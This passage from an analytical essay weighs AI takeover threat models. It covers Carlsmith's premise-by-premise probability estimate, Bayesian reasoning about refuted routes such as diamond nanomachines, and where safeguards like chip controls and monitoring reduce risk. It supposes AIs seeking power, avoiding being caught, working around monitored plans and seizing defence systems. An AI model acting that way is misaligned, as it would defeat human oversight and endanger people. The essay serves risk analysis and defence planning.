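He also considers AIs gaining power collectively. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counted four ways to gain a decisive advantage and stressed that they can occur together. For example, an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power through the economy might later find a way to make itself far more capable.

This is a good argument that ruling out an intelligence explosion doesn't settle the matter. But the three routes for a single AI all lead to faster or better thinking, so any obstacles that remain after that apply to all three. If new weapons require slow experiments, an AI that became superintelligent through extra hardware would wait as long for the results as one that rewrote its own code. Sotala's gradual route avoids some of these obstacles, because people hand over control of things that already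 exist.

A scenario also needs fewer steps if the AI only has to cause a catastrophe, so a missing step can prevent a takeover and still leave a risk of mass deaths. Sotala thinks it unwise to consider only a decisive strategic advantage, and adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe but not necessarily to rule the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he gives the example of an AI that attacks too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people.

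### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known estimate that multiplies the probabilities of several steps is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% |
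| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Versions that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive | 40% |
| 4. Some AIs in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

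The product is 5.1%, which he gave as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Most of the steps that takeover scenarios skip belong to Carlsmith's premise 5. He acknowledges that getting power is much harder than seeking it, and he lists many of the same physical obstacles as the sceptics. He also points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and very far from the defeat of humanity.

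The other five premises multiply to 12.8%, so the total is 12.8% times the probability of premise 5. The next table shows the total for several values of that probability. The last column sets premise 1 to 100% because AI has advanced much faster than Carlsmith expected in 2021.

| Premise 5 | Total with his other figures | Total with premise 1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
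| 40% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 12.8% | 19.8% |

Someone who lowers premise 5 from 40% to 10% because of the difficulties with factories should therefore cut the total to a quarter of its value. That still leaves a risk of 1% or 2%, which few people would accept when boarding an aircraft. Complete confidence that an AI could win would raise the total only to 12.8%, or 19.8% with the higher first premise. People who think disaster is nearly certain must disagree with Carlsmith about something else, most likely how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power.

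A missing step should lower the probability of premise 5 by less than it lowers the probability of a story, though. Premise 5 assumes that AIs have already escaped control badly enough to do $1 trillion of damage, so the world probably has a lot of automated equipment and rather weak safeguards by then. Some obstacles that look serious in 2026 would already be gone.

A missing step also affects only the part of the 40% that depends on it. Suppose a quarter of that figure comes from futures in which a takeover would work only with nanomachines. Ruling out nanomachines would lower premise 5 to 30% and the original total to 3.9%.

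Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and checked his answer with a three-premise version, which multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% and also gives about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also called the total a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and suggested adding a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because this range is so wide, the estimate is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for choosing between 5% and 8%.

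### The ship, the boilers and the saboteur

Takeover scenarios often include a route that later looks much harder than its author thought. Readers of titotal's investigation of diamond nanomachines argued about what to conclude when that happens.

One reader imagined Alice, who repeatedly warns that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert explains why the boilers are fine, Alice replies that the ship will still sink because it is going to hit a sandbar. The reader said she could be right, but people should notice that she has changed her reason and trust her prediction a little less.

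Another reader thought this misdescribed the argument. Alice's original warning was about a saboteur on board. When people asked how anyone could sabotage a ship, she mentioned the boilers as one possibility, but they weren't why she expected it to sink. The first reader answered that if a lone saboteur couldn't blow up the boilers, that would still be some evidence against the danger. Ruling out ten of the clearest methods would surely be reassuring, so ruling out one should be slightly reassuring too.

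Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how they could both be partly right. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Here the claim is that an AI has at least one workable route to takeover, and the evidence is that a particular route doesn't work. That route is certain to fail if the AI has no workable route at all, so the size of the revision depends on how likely it would be to fail even if another route worked.

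Suppose a reader starts at 50% and the failed route was the best anyone could offer. If some route does work, the best-known one has a good chance of being among those that do, so its failure would be fairly surprising. Say it had a 43% chance of failing in that case. The new probability is:

(0.5 × 0.43) ÷ (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 1) = 30%

If the route was only an illustration that the author picked because it was vivid, its failure would be much less surprising. With an 80% chance of failing even if some other route works, the result is:

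(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

So the estimate falls by 20 points in one case and by six in the other. It would stay the same only if the route was already certain to fail, which is hard to claim after presenting nanomachines as physically attainable. And if proof that the machines work would raise someone's estimate, proof that they don't work must lower it.

The two calculations assume that the route has definitely failed, but titotal's evidence showed only that diamond nanomachines are very hard to build. If investigations of workable routes would look this discouraging 30% of the time, the best-route estimate falls only to about 38%.

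Refuting more illustrations would lower the estimate less if they all failed for the same reason. Ten illustrations that failed for independent reasons would take the estimate from 50% to about 10%. But if all ten failed because they relied on diamond chemistry, the last nine failures would hardly change the estimate, and a route that used robots with guns would be just as likely as before.

### A later date, or a different disaster

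A hard step may delay a takeover more than it lowers the chance of one ever happening. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives takeover a 10% chance by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2100. If they then learned that replacing human workers would take 15 years longer than they thought, they might reasonably lower the first figure to 1% but the second only to 18%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore much more sensitive to such a delay than an estimate with no deadline.

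Delay can also reduce the eventual risk if people use the time. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal argues that the need for experiments would make an AI's plan easier to detect, and that a mistake might lead to a failed attack. Such a "warning shot" would probably bring more monitoring and safety research, making the next AI's task harder. If each extra year gave people a 5% chance of solving the problem for good, a ten-year delay would remove about 40% of the remaining risk.

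People don't always act on warnings, though. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions continued. He also thinks the period of obvious warnings could be short, because an AI that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it shouldn't get caught.

An obstacle can also make one kind of disaster less likely and leave another unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control. They divide the total risk according to whether a global catastrophe comes first:

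total risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. For example, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 80%, the risk of a permanent outcome through catastrophe is 2%. If people also have a 3% chance of gradually losing control without a catastrophe, the total risk is 5%. Proving that an AI's attack plan is half as likely to work would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5%, but the total risk would only fall to 4%.

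The risk estimate could fall by less than that, because an AI that can't win by force might wait for people to hand over control. Part of the probability could then move from the sudden route to the slow one. But slow routes have missing steps too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for neglecting how societies absorb new technology, and considers their forecasts "rather unlikely" as a result. Moving all the lost probability to the slow route without an argument would therefore add another unsupported assumption.

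### Which step to guard

These calculations also show where protection would reduce risk the most. In the example with ten independent routes, blocking one lowers the total risk only from 65% to 61%. If all ten routes share a prerequisite that has a 20% chance of being met, blocking one route changes almost nothing, but halving the chance of the prerequisite halves the total risk.

Governments should therefore look first for a step that many routes need and that is reasonably cheap to obstruct. It needn't be the hardest step for the AI, because halving the chance of any essential step halves the chance of the whole route. Getting advanced chips is an obvious candidate, because few companies make them and an AI needs computing power whatever its plan.

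Monitoring the most likely plans can still help. titotal suggests that an AI forced to avoid a monitored plan might have to choose one that is orders of magnitude harder. Monitoring helps little if the AI has a second plan nearly as good as the first. Sienicki and Sienicki add that several safeguards may fail together if they depend on the same communications or institutions.

Buterin draws a different lesson from his criticism of *AI 2027*. He argues that if defences can work, people don't have to rely entirely on making one dominant AI safe. He prefers to "armor the sheep" by making people and infrastructure harder to attack, rather than give one authority the power to hunt for every threat. A powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack, but it would have to defeat thousands of local systems separately.

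He therefore thinks that racing to build the leading AI, or keeping every capable model secret, could make people less safe. He would rather superintelligence arrived in ten years than in three. He thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware might be the least intrusive of the reliable ways to slow it down, though he worries that armed forces would demand an exemption. These policies are consistent if people use the time the treaty gives them to build defences, but the treaty would do much less good if nobody installed them.

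Spreading AI widely also gives attackers access to it. Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Restricting the best models can reduce the danger of a terrorist with a bioweapon but increase the danger of a small group seizing power, and giving more people access can do the reverse. Barak doesn't think either extreme would end well, and guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems rather than a single event.

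The difficulty of each step can help with this choice. In computer security, an attacker mostly needs information, and Barak thinks helping defenders is at least as important as holding attackers back. Someone planning a biological, chemical or nuclear attack also needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon without being caught. Barak worries most about biology, because many people may be able to get the materials, and information may be the main thing they lack. He thinks restricting what AI models will explain can only delay the danger there, since freely available models keep improving.

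He would use that time to build defences similar to Buterin's and to screen more DNA orders. These measures make the physical steps harder whether the attacker is an AI or a person, and most would also help in a natural pandemic. They also avoid much of the conflict between controlling AI and distributing it, because a company can refuse to make dangerous DNA without deciding who may use AI.
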